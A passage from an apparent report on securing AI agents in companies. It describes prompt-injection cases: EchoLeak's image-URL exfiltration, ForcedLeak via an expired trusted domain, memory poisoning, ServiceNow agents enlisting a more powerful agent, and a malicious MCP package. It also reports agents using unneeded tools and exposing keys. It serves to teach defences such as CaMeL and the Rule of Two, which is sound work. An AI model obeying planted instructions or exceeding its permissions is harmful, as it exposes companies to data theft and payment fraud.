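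After an injection, investigators also need to know what the agent had read. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a standard inventory of what an agent may do and what evidence it leaves behind, including logs of retrieved material, prompts, tool calls and approvals. Without a retrieval log, the manufacturer could see that the agent had changed a supplier's account number but might struggle to trace the change to a particular email.

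### Why a stronger login does not stop the agent

Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, does not stop the supplier email from steering an agent. Even phishing-resistant versions don't help, because the attacker never signs in. The manager signed in properly, perhaps hours earlier, and the agent has held a valid token since then.

Checking permissions again at every step helps against only some attacks. Microsoft advises companies to make each system verify the agent's role and scope on every call instead of trusting the program that coordinates the agent. This would stop an agent that tried to open payroll files without permission, but it would allow the change to the supplier's bank details because the account has permission to edit them. Tymshare's operating system likewise checked the compiler's permission and correctly found that it had access.

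A useful check has to apply to the action itself, such as having an employee approve each new account number. Strong logins still matter for shared agents, because an attacker may need an employee's account to ask the agent anything.

### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

Attackers can also misuse an agent's permissions without influencing the agent. Drift is an AI chat agent for sales enquiries from the software company Salesloft. Customers connected it to their own systems, especially Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. Drift held access tokens for these connections, and in August 2025 attackers used stolen tokens to take data directly from the connected systems.

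According to The Hacker News (2025), the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, and explored the Salesloft and Drift systems between March and June. They later entered Drift's cloud environment and obtained customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft's September update still did not explain how the attackers got into the GitHub account or the cloud environment.

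*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's finding that the attackers exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems between about 8 and 18 August. They queried records of customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. They then searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud and the data platform Snowflake. They also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts that customers had connected to Drift.

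Estimates of how many companies lost data vary widely. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*), while Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". By September, The Hacker News had counted 22 companies that confirmed they were affected. Google did not describe all the organisations in its count as confirmed victims, so its figure is best read as the number that may have been exposed.

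The attackers ran their own software against Salesforce. Nothing in Google's account suggests that they sent Drift a deceptive message or that its language model made a mistake. An ordinary program with the same stored tokens would have been just as useful to them, so the breach is evidence of the danger of collecting many companies' permissions in one place, not of the danger of prompt injection.

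Theft and manipulation also leave different traces. Larsen and colleagues could give companies a list of unfamiliar internet addresses and program names to search for in their logs. A manipulated agent usually connects from its normal address using its normal software, so the logs contain no unfamiliar addresses or names to find.

The remedies differ too. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August, and Google said the attacks then stopped. Revoking a manipulated agent's token also stops the agent, but if the company issues a new token and restarts the agent unchanged, the next malicious email may manipulate it again.

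### Least privilege for open-ended tasks

Least privilege means giving an account only the permissions its task needs. It limits the blast radius, which is everything that can be harmed if one account or agent goes wrong. Developers can list in advance the permissions needed by a program that copies yesterday's invoices into an archive, but they can't know exactly what an agent told to handle routine supplier requests will need until the emails arrive.

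One supplier may email to ask for a copy of an invoice, another to give a new phone number, and a third to say it has changed banks. If the agent uses a permanent account, that account must have all the permissions needed for every kind of email the company wants the agent to handle. Each email needs only a small part of those permissions, and the rest are available to an attacker.

Permissions also tend to grow. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role because the first use seems harmless. The team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so the team lets it make changes too, without reconsidering the original role. Teams also grant temporary administrator access to get a trial working, but set no expiry date and never remove the access.

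Agents may use excess permissions even when nobody attacks them. Goel gave five tools to an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced, and ran each of several scenarios ten times. One task required only tools for reading and writing files, but in four of the ten runs the agent used a command line, which can do much more. When Goel shortened the list of permitted tools, the agent never used the command line, though successful runs fell from seven to six.

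The experiment also compared two kinds of protection. In one scenario, every command the agent ran had access to secret keys, and the agent exposed them in all ten runs. Removing the keys reduced this to zero, and the agent still completed every task. In a separate scenario with instructions hidden in files, a content filter reduced unsafe behaviour only from nine runs to five. Ten runs are too few for reliable percentages, but removing keys is likely to be more effective because an agent can't leak a key it has no access to, whereas a filter has to recognise each attack.

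### What companies say about their agents

Many companies are giving agents more freedom before they can fully track what the agents do. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, written for the trade publication Help Net Security, Zorz (2026) reported a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent said their organisations now let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live production system with nobody checking its work.

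In the survey, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. A company may know which databases an agent uses without having a complete record of what it did there. The lower figure is the relevant one for investigating a fraudulent payment.

Three-quarters of the organisations surveyed reported at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter reported an agent that connected to a system without security approval, and similar shares reported one that reached data it shouldn't have seen or started an action nobody had approved. The figures can't show how often agents caused serious harm, because "warning sign" is a broad category and the answers are self-reported. The 70% figure also doesn't distinguish an agent that books meetings from one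 that sends payments.

Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can reach matters more than predicting every threat, but only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells software for restricting connections between systems, told Zorz that companies plan to tighten access once they understand an agent better, but rarely get round to it. Illumio benefits if companies accept this explanation, but it fits the pattern of growing permissions that Microsoft describes.

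The design of available agents may add to the problem. Dutta and Moharir examined the documentation of 13 open-source agents and found that seven combined high autonomy with powerful tools. They treat this combination as a reason to review an agent carefully, but it doesn't mean the agent is unsafe. A company can install one of the seven with narrow permissions and an approval step.

### Permissions for one task at a time

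An agent's permissions can change with its needs from task to task. Microsoft's July guidance recommends giving each agent a stable identity with minimal permissions and adding more only while a task requires them. Agents should use separate roles or tools for reading and changing data, and should need additional approval for actions such as deleting or exporting it.

In October 2026, Microsoft announced a system that does this automatically, as part of its AI security system, Project Perception (Abdo, 2026, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*). *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a feature called Dynamic Permissions, which limits an agent's access to its assignment and the time needed to complete it. The agent can never receive a permission that the employee sponsoring it lacks, and company rules may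 restrict it further. In the earlier notation, its permissions are at most U ∩ C ∩ T, where C is what company rules allow and T is what the current task needs.

A second feature continually assesses how risky the agent's behaviour is, using information from its login, the data it handles and the network. If the risk rises, a third feature can narrow the agent's access during the task. The agent might keep permission to read data but lose permission to change it, or have to wait for a person's approval. The company could isolate or stop the agent at the highest risk levels.

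Microsoft's Guardian Agents are AI programs that monitor other agents and can intervene. Human managers set the policies and approval thresholds, according to ICTjournal's *Microsoft renforce la protection des agents IA autonomes* (2026), which described the system as still in preview. Microsoft argues that a company shouldn't trust an agent merely because the company introduced it, Lagonsin reports in *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents* (2026).

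If the manufacturer used such a system, the agent might start the morning with permission only to read mail and look up suppliers. When the fraudulent email led it to request editing access, the system could detect that the sender was unfamiliar and ask the manager to approve the change. An injected instruction to export personnel files would fail because the task wouldn't include that permission.

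The protection is weaker when the attack resembles the assigned work. The manager may edit supplier records, company rules may allow it, and the agent's task is to handle supplier requests, so a change of bank details could fall within all three limits. The attack then fails only if the risk assessment flags it or an approval rule covers all such changes. Injection detectors face roughly the same problem of recognising a suspicious request from its context. A Guardian Agent that reads the attacker's text might also be manipulated.

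Time limits have a similar weakness. If the agent has editing access for ten minutes of an eight-hour day, a thief with a copy of its token can use that access for only about 2% of the day. But a malicious email may prompt the agent to request the access, and then the ten minutes begin when the attacker needs them. Time limits therefore protect better against token theft than against manipulation of the agent. Even against theft, they have to cover refresh tokens, which let a program get new access tokens when the old ones expire. Drift's tokens included both access and refresh tokens.

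A company also can't restrict an agent it doesn't know about. Microsoft is extending its discovery system to 60 types of agent that run on employees' computers, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to EconoTimes, an installed agent doesn't appear in the inventory until the system observes activity from it.

### Whether agents only inherit existing problems

Some security specialists think companies are treating an old problem as a new one. Tymshare's confused deputy predates language models by decades. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Convective's example of the old application supports this view, and Goel attributes many agent risks to excessive permissions and ambient authority rather than to a new kind of software flaw.

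On this view, an agent mostly exposes a company's past carelessness about access. An employee may have had access to a folder of salary data for years without knowing it was there, but an agent that searches everything the employee can open may find it in seconds. The company should have removed that access long ago, and removing it now would protect the data from curious colleagues and phishers as well as from the agent.

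The argument explains the size of the possible damage very well, but it explains less about who can cause it. The old application in Convective's example may have used its excessive permissions only in ways its programmers had coded. An outsider needed a software flaw or a stolen key to use them any other way. If the new agent reads incoming email, anyone who can send an email can try to influence how it uses the same permissions, so far more people have a chance to misuse them.

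Cleaning up old access would not remove this risk entirely. Even if the manufacturer limited its agent to the four tools it needs to handle supplier requests, the fraudulent email could still work, because changing bank details is part of the agent's job. David C's description of language models as inherently confusable applies whatever permissions an agent has.

How much risk an agent adds depends on what it replaces. If it replaces an accounts clerk who no longer has access, the company's risk may rise or fall depending on which of the two is easier for outsiders to deceive. If it takes over an account that previously ran only fixed code, it adds risk because outsiders can now influence an account that no email could influence before. It also adds risk when it works alongside an employee who keeps full access, because an attacker can then try to deceive either of them.

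Companies should therefore start by removing unnecessary permissions, as the objection says. This limits the damage from phishing, stolen tokens and manipulated agents, even when nobody recognises the attack. But the claim that agents create no new risk is too strong for any agent that reads untrusted content and can act on it. The company still has to decide which actions such an agent may take without approval, using the permissions it needs.

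## How combining data access and tools opens new routes for attack

Companies often approve an agent's tools one at a time, which can miss the risk of combining them. Suppose the manufacturer's IT staff want the agent that handles supplier requests to read incoming mail, search the contracts folder, and send email. With all three tools, the agent can read an outsider's email, follow an instruction in it to look up the prices a rival supplier charges, and mail them to the outsider. Yet each tool looks safe on its own, because reading and searching change nothing, the manager already has access to the contracts folder, and every employee sends email.

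An agent chains tools when it uses the output of one as the input of the next within a single task. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from chaining, since even a short reply to a supplier may draw on an email, an order and a contract. But chaining also lets text from the first tool influence what the agent does with the third, and checking each tool's permissions separately does not reveal the problem.

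Data access and tools can also combine across two agents. RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, describes a model that summarises an untrusted document and passes the summary to a second agent with write access to a production system. The document's author can then influence that system without having been given access to it.

### The three-part condition and the Rule of Two

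Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. The attacker needs the untrusted content to instruct the agent, the private data to have something to steal, and the external communication to get the data out.

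An outward channel is the hardest of the three conditions to identify. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, even just to load an image, and any link the agent shows to a user who might click it. A single tool can also meet all three conditions. GitHub's official MCP server could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code, and expose that code by publishing proposed changes. MCP encourages users to combine tools from different publishers, and a publisher can't protect users from the combinations they assemble.

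Meta turned this condition into a broader design rule. It also borrowed from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison's *Chromium Docs* (2025) quotes Chromium's guideline from 2019, which allows code to combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

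- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a database record. If a task needs all three properties, the agent should not work autonomously, so a person must approve its actions or the company needs another reliable check. In Meta's example of an email assistant, a developer could make it accept mail only from trusted senders (removing A), run it without private data (removing B), or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (limiting C).

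The main difference is in the third part. Willison's condition covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*, whereas Meta's rule also covers harmful changes. Meta's rule applies to a session, so an agent may switch from one permitted pair to another. For example, it could browse the web, then read internal systems after permanently losing its ability to communicate.

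| Agent | Willison's condition for data theft | Meta's Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Reads outside email, searches contracts, sends email | Met | Needs supervision |
| Reads outside email and searches contracts, but cannot send or change anything | Not met | May run alone |
| Browses the web on an isolated machine with no company data | Not met | May run alone |
| Reads outside email and edits supplier records, but cannot send anything | **Not met** | **Needs supervision** |

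Meta's diagram originally labeled each pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent that processes untrusted input and can change things could do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, not only confidential data, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". An agent that can change things only in an isolated test environment therefore lacks B, while one that can change supplier records has it.

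### Counting the routes

Suppose the manufacturer's agent reads three kinds of untrusted input: supplier emails, a public enquiry form and websites. It can search four sensitive stores, which hold contracts, customer records, payroll data and product designs. It has two exits, outgoing email and web requests. An instruction in any input could direct the agent to any store and then to any exit, so the number of possible routes is

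inputs × stores × exits = 3 × 4 × 2 = 24.

A third exit, such as the ability to create public links to files, adds 12 routes at once.

| Change to the agent | Calculation | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 4 × 2 | 24 |
| Add a third exit | 3 × 4 × 3 | 36 |
| Add a fourth input | 4 × 4 × 2 | 32 |
| Add a fifth store | 3 × 5 × 2 | 30 |
| Remove one store | 3 × 3 × 2 | 18 |
| Remove one exit | 3 × 4 × 1 | 12 |
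| Remove every exit | 3 × 4 × 0 | 0 |

Removing an exit reduces the total most here because there are fewer exits than other parts. Removing one of the two exits halves the total, while removing one of the four stores cuts it by a quarter. Willison also thinks exits are usually the easiest of the three parts to remove.

The company can keep all its tools and still reduce the number of routes by dividing the work between two agents. If one agent has two inputs, two stores and one exit, and the other has one input, two stores and one exit, there are (2 × 2 × 1) + (1 × 2 × 1) = 6 routes instead of 24. This works only if the agents don't pass text to each other.

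The chance of a successful attack depends on how well each route is protected, as well as on the number of routes. Suppose one agent has 36 well-protected routes, each with a 0.1% chance of working, and another has 12 poorly protected routes, each with a 2% chance. The expected number of working routes is 0.036 for the first agent (36 × 0.001) and 0.24 for the second (12 × 0.02), so the second is much more exposed despite having a third as many routes. The routes are also not independent, because the same model reads every input. Some routes matter more than others, since a leaked payroll file usually does more harm than a leaked product brochure.

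Dehghantanha recommends drawing a diagram of the steps that lead from an outsider's text to the harmful action, with the technique and conditions each step needs. A company can then see where a defence would interrupt the most serious routes.

An agent with no exits has a count of zero but can still delete contracts or corrupt customer records. The count can also be too low if the list of exits is incomplete, and the developers of Microsoft 365 Copilot missed an exit.

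### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending one email. Aim Security named the attack EchoLeak, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) analyse it in a paper of the same name.

The attack began when an employee received an email that looked like ordinary business correspondence. The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email along with internal material. Copilot could read the employee's mail and any files the employee could open, so its answer could include sensitive details from either.

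Copilot couldn't send email, but its answers could contain images, which the employee's app fetched automatically. The request for an image carried the data through a Microsoft Teams service on Copilot's list of approved addresses to the attacker's server. Someone who checked only a list of Copilot's tools might have missed this route.

Security researchers call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because nobody had to click anything, although the employee did have to use Copilot. Reddy and Gujral note that an earlier version put a link in the answer and would have required a click. The app that displayed the answer removed that step by loading images automatically, so the attack depended on the app as well as on the model.

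EchoLeak got past Microsoft's detector for injected instructions, its filter for outside links and its list of approved addresses. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published it on 11 June, and customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world attack of its kind because it worked on a commercial product, but Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against real victims.

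To get the same files by phishing, an attacker would typically have had to get the employee to sign in on a page that relayed the login to the real site. EchoLeak required no such mistake, but the attacker had to wait for the employee to ask Copilot a suitable question and received only what Copilot included in the image address. A phisher with a stolen session could have chosen what to look for and kept looking.

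### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with customer records. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Noma Security told Salesforce about the ForcedLeak flaw on 28 July 2025. The flaw affected companies that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns public web form submissions into sales leads.

The malicious text entered through the form, which is meant to accept text from strangers. It stayed in the customer database until an employee used Agentforce during normal work, according to Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025). The agent could then reach sensitive customer data. As in EchoLeak, the data could leave through a web address that the product trusted. Here the domain's registration had expired, so an attacker could have bought it and received whatever the agent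 sent there.

The employee had to use the agent but did not have to click a malicious link. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reported that by 8 September Salesforce had regained control of the domain and begun blocking Agentforce from sending output to untrusted addresses. Salesforce also advised customers to check their leads for unusual submissions, since any text planted before the fix would still be in their records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* said the flaw could have allowed data theft, and no victims are publicly known.

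A phisher who wanted the same customer data would have needed an employee to sign in to Salesforce on a fake page, approve a malicious application, or export the records and send them. Submitting the form would have achieved little on its own, because a salesperson who ignores an odd enquiry gives nothing away. But a phisher who obtained a suitable login could have exported customer records in bulk, much as the attackers in the Salesloft Drift case did with stolen tokens.

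Microsoft and Salesforce both closed the route through which data could leave. Willison found that vendors fixed almost all such flaws promptly, usually in this way. This stops the known theft, but the agent still reads strangers' text and has access to private data, so attackers can steal data again if they find another route that the vendor overlooked. In April 2026, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) recorded that Capsule Security had again found ways to extract corporate data through public forms, this time from both Agentforce and Microsoft Copilot Studio. Both vendors issued patches.

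### Changing bank details without an exit

Suppose the manufacturer responds to these cases by blocking every way its supplier agent could send data out. The agent can still read the mailbox and edit supplier records, but it can't send mail, load outside images or contact any other system. When the fraudulent supplier's email arrives, the agent enters the new account number. The company then pays the next invoice into the attacker's account, even though the agent has no route for data theft and Willison's three-part condition is not met.

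The condition still holds for data theft, because no private data has left the company. The payment should not count as an exit, since it sends the attacker money rather than private data, and the company's ordinary accounting software may make it weeks later without involving the agent. Dehghantanha lists fraud and data theft as separate goals, and a company needs to check for both.

Meta's Rule of Two covers this case. The email is an untrustworthy input, the supplier database is a sensitive system, and editing a record changes state, so the agent needs supervision. But the company has to recognise the database as sensitive. Ayzenberg's clarification is important for payment fraud because a supplier prints its account number on every invoice, so a manager who thinks B refers only to secrets might let the agent run unsupervised.

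Supervision can also fail, and Meta warns that a user may confirm an action without looking. An employee who sees only a request to update a supplier's bank details has little reason to refuse. The employee could decide better if the request also showed that the new details came from an email whose sender had never written to the company before.

A 2025 paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft, reviewed by Willison (2025) in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, proposes a stricter principle. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. This covers the bank details whether or not the agent can send data outside the company. To apply the principle without stopping all useful work, the software has to track which actions depend on the untrusted input.

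### Labelling data by its origin

Data-flow tracking provides that information. The software labels each piece of content with its origin, gives the same label to anything derived from it, and blocks sensitive actions that depend on untrusted content. Security researchers developed the underlying theory in the 1970s. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods for agents, concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from how a text influences an agent, as well as from what the text says. For example, a filter that looks for suspicious wording would not flag a bank account number, even if it came from an untrusted source.

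Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023. One language model plans the work and never sees untrusted content, while a second, quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. An email can therefore mislead the second model, but it can't give instructions to the first.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives an example that shows why that separation is not enough. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can alter the notes can get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The agent still carries out its planned steps in order, but it sends the document to the attacker.

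CaMeL addresses this by having the planning model write its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program one step at a time. It records where each value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, although they are closer to labels than to Hardy's capabilities, which themselves granted access to a file. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules.

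Applied to the fraudulent supplier email, the process could look like this:

| Step | Component | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the manager's request into a program | Planning model | Trusted plan |
| Fetch the email | Mailbox tool | Untrusted text |
| Extract the new account number | Quarantined model | Untrusted number |
| Check the rule on bank details | Interpreter | Change blocked or sent to the manager for approval |

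The number remains untrusted even though a model has extracted it and put it in a neat format. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of CaMeL, define this precisely. They rank origins from most to least trusted as the program's own constants, the user's request, the output of outside tools, and the output of the quarantined model. If a value y depends on x₁ to xₙ, and L is the level of distrust, then

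L(y) = max(L(x₁), …, L(xₙ)).

A value is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy source. One sample rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from untrusted content. The manufacturer would need a similar rule for changes to account numbers, because the accounting software that later makes the payment would read the fraudulent number from the company's own database.

The rule would also block a genuine supplier's new bank account number, since that arrives by email too. CaMeL can show where a number came from but not whether it is correct. The manufacturer could have an employee call the supplier to confirm the change, or let suppliers update their details through a portal with a secure login and treat the portal as a trusted source.

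### What CaMeL does not prevent

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that designs that write the plan in advance struggle when the untrusted data itself specifies what needs doing. The manager's instruction to handle routine supplier requests has this problem, because the planning model can't read the requests. It would have to write a separate branch for each likely kind of request, such as to send a copy of an invoice or to update a phone number.

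An attacker can still influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and demonstrated it on agents that operate a screen. When an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice, the agent followed its planned routine for dismissing such notices, which took it to a malicious site. The attacker could not add a step to the plan but could make the agent run a legitimate step in the wrong place. In the supplier case, the company would have to make sure every branch was safe even if the quarantined model misread the email.

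*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies three further gaps for companies. CaMeL treats the user's initial request as trusted, including any text from a stranger that an employee pastes into it. Untrusted content can also distort the answer the user reads. Finally, information may leak through side channels, which are observable features of the program's behaviour, such as how long it takes to run.

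Someone also has to write and update the rules. If the rules send employees too many actions to approve, employees may start approving everything. Willison, who considers CaMeL the first credible defence against prompt injection, shares this concern and recalls that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Willison also notes that developers have to build CaMeL into an application, so it doesn't help users who connect tools to an existing agent. Those users can only avoid the dangerous combination.

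### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces an agent's ability to do useful work. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, but two later tests showed a considerably larger drop in performance.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks in which one agent assigned work to four specialised agents. Applying CaMeL to each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

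*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a larger gap on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw lets the agent choose its next step after seeing each result, and some attacks succeeded against it. Its developers had an interest in the outcome and had to adapt CaMeL's published software for the comparison, so a team specialising in CaMeL might be able to complete more than 29 tasks with it.

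Much of CaMeL's disadvantage comes from planning without seeing the data. An ordinary agent can look at a search result and work out its format, but CaMeL's planning model has to write code for a result that doesn't exist yet. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a description of each tool's output format before CaMeL performed reasonably well. A company can write each description once, but other companies publish many of the tools agents use and may change them.

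Operating a screen is harder still, because the plan has to anticipate whatever may appear there. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, plans for such tasks averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo. Their version of CaMeL kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any rules on data, so the 21.6-point loss reflects only the fixed plan. If a company also blocked payments based on untrusted content, its agent would fail more tasks or need employees to approve them. The two strongest models had smaller losses, so the loss may shrink as models get better at planning.

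In a separate test based on AgentDojo, the same team found that CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Almost all of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

A company using a recent model may still have reason to accept the work lost to CaMeL, because the test used a fixed set of attacks. Attackers who practise against a particular system do far better, as Anthropic's coding tests of Fable 5.1 showed. CaMeL's fixed plan doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack, so it should hold up better against new wording. That protection makes the lost work easier to justify for an agent that changes bank details than for one that sorts newsletters.

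### Designs that build on CaMeL

CaMeL checks each tool call just before it runs, so it may detect a problem only after the agent has done part of the work. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT, published in September 2026, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a map of every path the agent could take, then uses a model checker, software that tests such maps against formal rules, to look for a path that breaks a rule.

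This allows rules about the order of events. The manufacturer could require an employee to confirm the number with the supplier before any plan changes a bank account. If a plan lacks that step, CaMeLoT describes the failing path to the planning model, which can then revise the plan. CaMeL's checks during execution remain necessary because some facts, such as whether a recipient is allowed to read a file, become known only while the program runs. CaMeLoT also simplifies loops, which sometimes makes it reject a safe plan.

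Other designs don't require a complete plan in advance. Foerster and colleagues describe Fides, a 2025 system whose planning model chooses one action at a time but still can't see what the tools return. *From Agent Traces to Trust* also covers Agent-Sentry, a 2026 system that checks whether untrusted sources have influenced the sensitive details of a tool call, such as a payment's recipient.

Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL to groups of agents, because its protection can fail when one agent includes untrusted text in its instructions to another. Their version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels attached to the data. No attack in their test succeeded against it, but it reduced the share of tasks completed by a further 3.2 points on average.

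## How a bad instruction spreads from one agent to other systems

The manufacturer can delete the fraudulent supplier email and still pay the attacker months later, because the false account number may already be in the agent's stored memory, in records that other agents read, or in a request that one agent has passed to another. A false number can also arrive without an email, through a component that many agents share, such as an MCP server or an extension.

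Honest mistakes spread the same way. If a genuine supplier mistypes its account number, or an agent copies the number from another firm's invoice, each later agent that relies on it repeats the error. International account numbers include check digits that catch most typing errors, but they don't catch a valid number that belongs to the wrong company.

### Stored memory

Many agents save notes between sessions, and the program adds them to later prompts so that users don't have to repeat themselves. Suppose an attacker's email leads the supplier agent to save a note that the supplier has changed banks and that the manager accepts updates from this sender. Weeks later, an employee asks the agent to prepare a payment, and it fills in the attacker's account number even though the email is no longer in the prompt. The agent would also reuse a wrong account number that was saved by mistake.

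*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes SpAIware, an attack that researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT in September 2024. A web page that ChatGPT visited planted instructions in its long-term memory, and those instructions then applied to every later conversation. A month later, another demonstration used the same memory to make ChatGPT repeatedly fetch new instructions from a page the attacker controlled, so the attacker could change ChatGPT's behaviour after the initial attack.

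An attacker may not need a web page to plant false entries in an agent's memory. Chu cites an experiment called MINJA, which did so only by sending the agent queries, with a success rate of 98.2%. That figure counts entries that reached the memory, and some may never lead to a harmful action. Chu also found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, so a company can't learn much about its agents' memory from a low attack success rate on a standard test.

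### Documents and records that other agents read

Agents often write their output where other agents look for facts. The supplier agent might enter the new account number in the supplier database and include it in a summary of recent emails. A payments agent that reads the database, or a purchasing agent that finds the summary, would then treat the attacker's number as if the manufacturer had supplied it. Unless the software tracks the source of its data, the record won't show that the number came from a stranger's email.

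In December 2025, researchers demonstrated this kind of attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise and called it GeminiJack. According to Brodt and colleagues, an outsider only had to share a document or calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. When the assistant later retrieved it, the assistant followed the instructions and leaked company data. Another demonstration that month, AgentHopper, spread instructions between AI coding assistants through the repositories where developers store code.

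An attacker may not need to share anything with the company directly. Dehghantanha notes that attackers can plant text in open wikis and forums that an agent's search index covers. The text may have no visible effect until someone asks a question that leads the agent to retrieve it.

### Hand-offs between agents

Even if the supplier agent cannot pay anyone, it may be able to send a payments agent a request to settle an invoice. That request would come from another company agent, and the payments agent might never receive the email behind it. The request might contain only the supplier's name, an amount and the false account number, with no suspicious wording to detect. It would look the same if the number were an honest mistake.

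The security company AppOmni tested such a hand-off in 2025 on Now Assist, the agent system of ServiceNow, whose software many companies use for internal support tickets. AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello created an account that could open tickets but not read other people's, then opened a ticket with instructions in its description. When an administrator used an agent that sorts and summarises tickets, that agent read the description and called in a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into Costello's ticket, where Costello's account could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout the test.

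In other tests, the agents gave a user administrator rights and emailed data outside the company. The second agent had more powerful tools, but both agents ran with the administrator's permissions, because Now Assist normally uses the permissions of whoever starts the task. The company had given the sorting agent few tools, but that could limit the damage only if the agent couldn't enlist another agent with more tools. It could do so by default, because Now Assist put agents deployed in the same channel on one team and let them find each other.

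ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were working as intended and clarified its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) quoted Costello as saying the discovery was more alarming than a bug because the behavior was intended. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, but its account of the test describes the settings in enough detail for customers to check their own. MIT's AI Agent Index lists the finding as risk research, not an incident, and no victims are publicly known.

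### Shared components

Suppose the manufacturer's agent looks up bank details through an MCP server that hundreds of companies use. An attacker who altered the server could make it return a false account number for every supplier. A bug in an update, such as one that drops leading zeros from account numbers, would reach the same companies.

The best-known malicious MCP server, postmark-mcp, stole email. The package let agents send messages through the email service Postmark, which had no part in creating it. The first 15 versions were harmless, but version 1.0.16 secretly sent a copy of every email to an outside server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, dates from 26 September 2025.

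Koi, the security company that discovered the change, counted about 1,500 downloads a week. Its estimate of 300 affected organisations is a guess that assumes a fifth of those downloads were in active use. The developer soon deleted the package from the public registry, but the copies already installed kept stealing email.

In this case, the agent called an email tool, and the tool sent the email to an extra recipient written into its code, where the model couldn't see it. No model was deceived, and an injection detector would have found no suspicious text.

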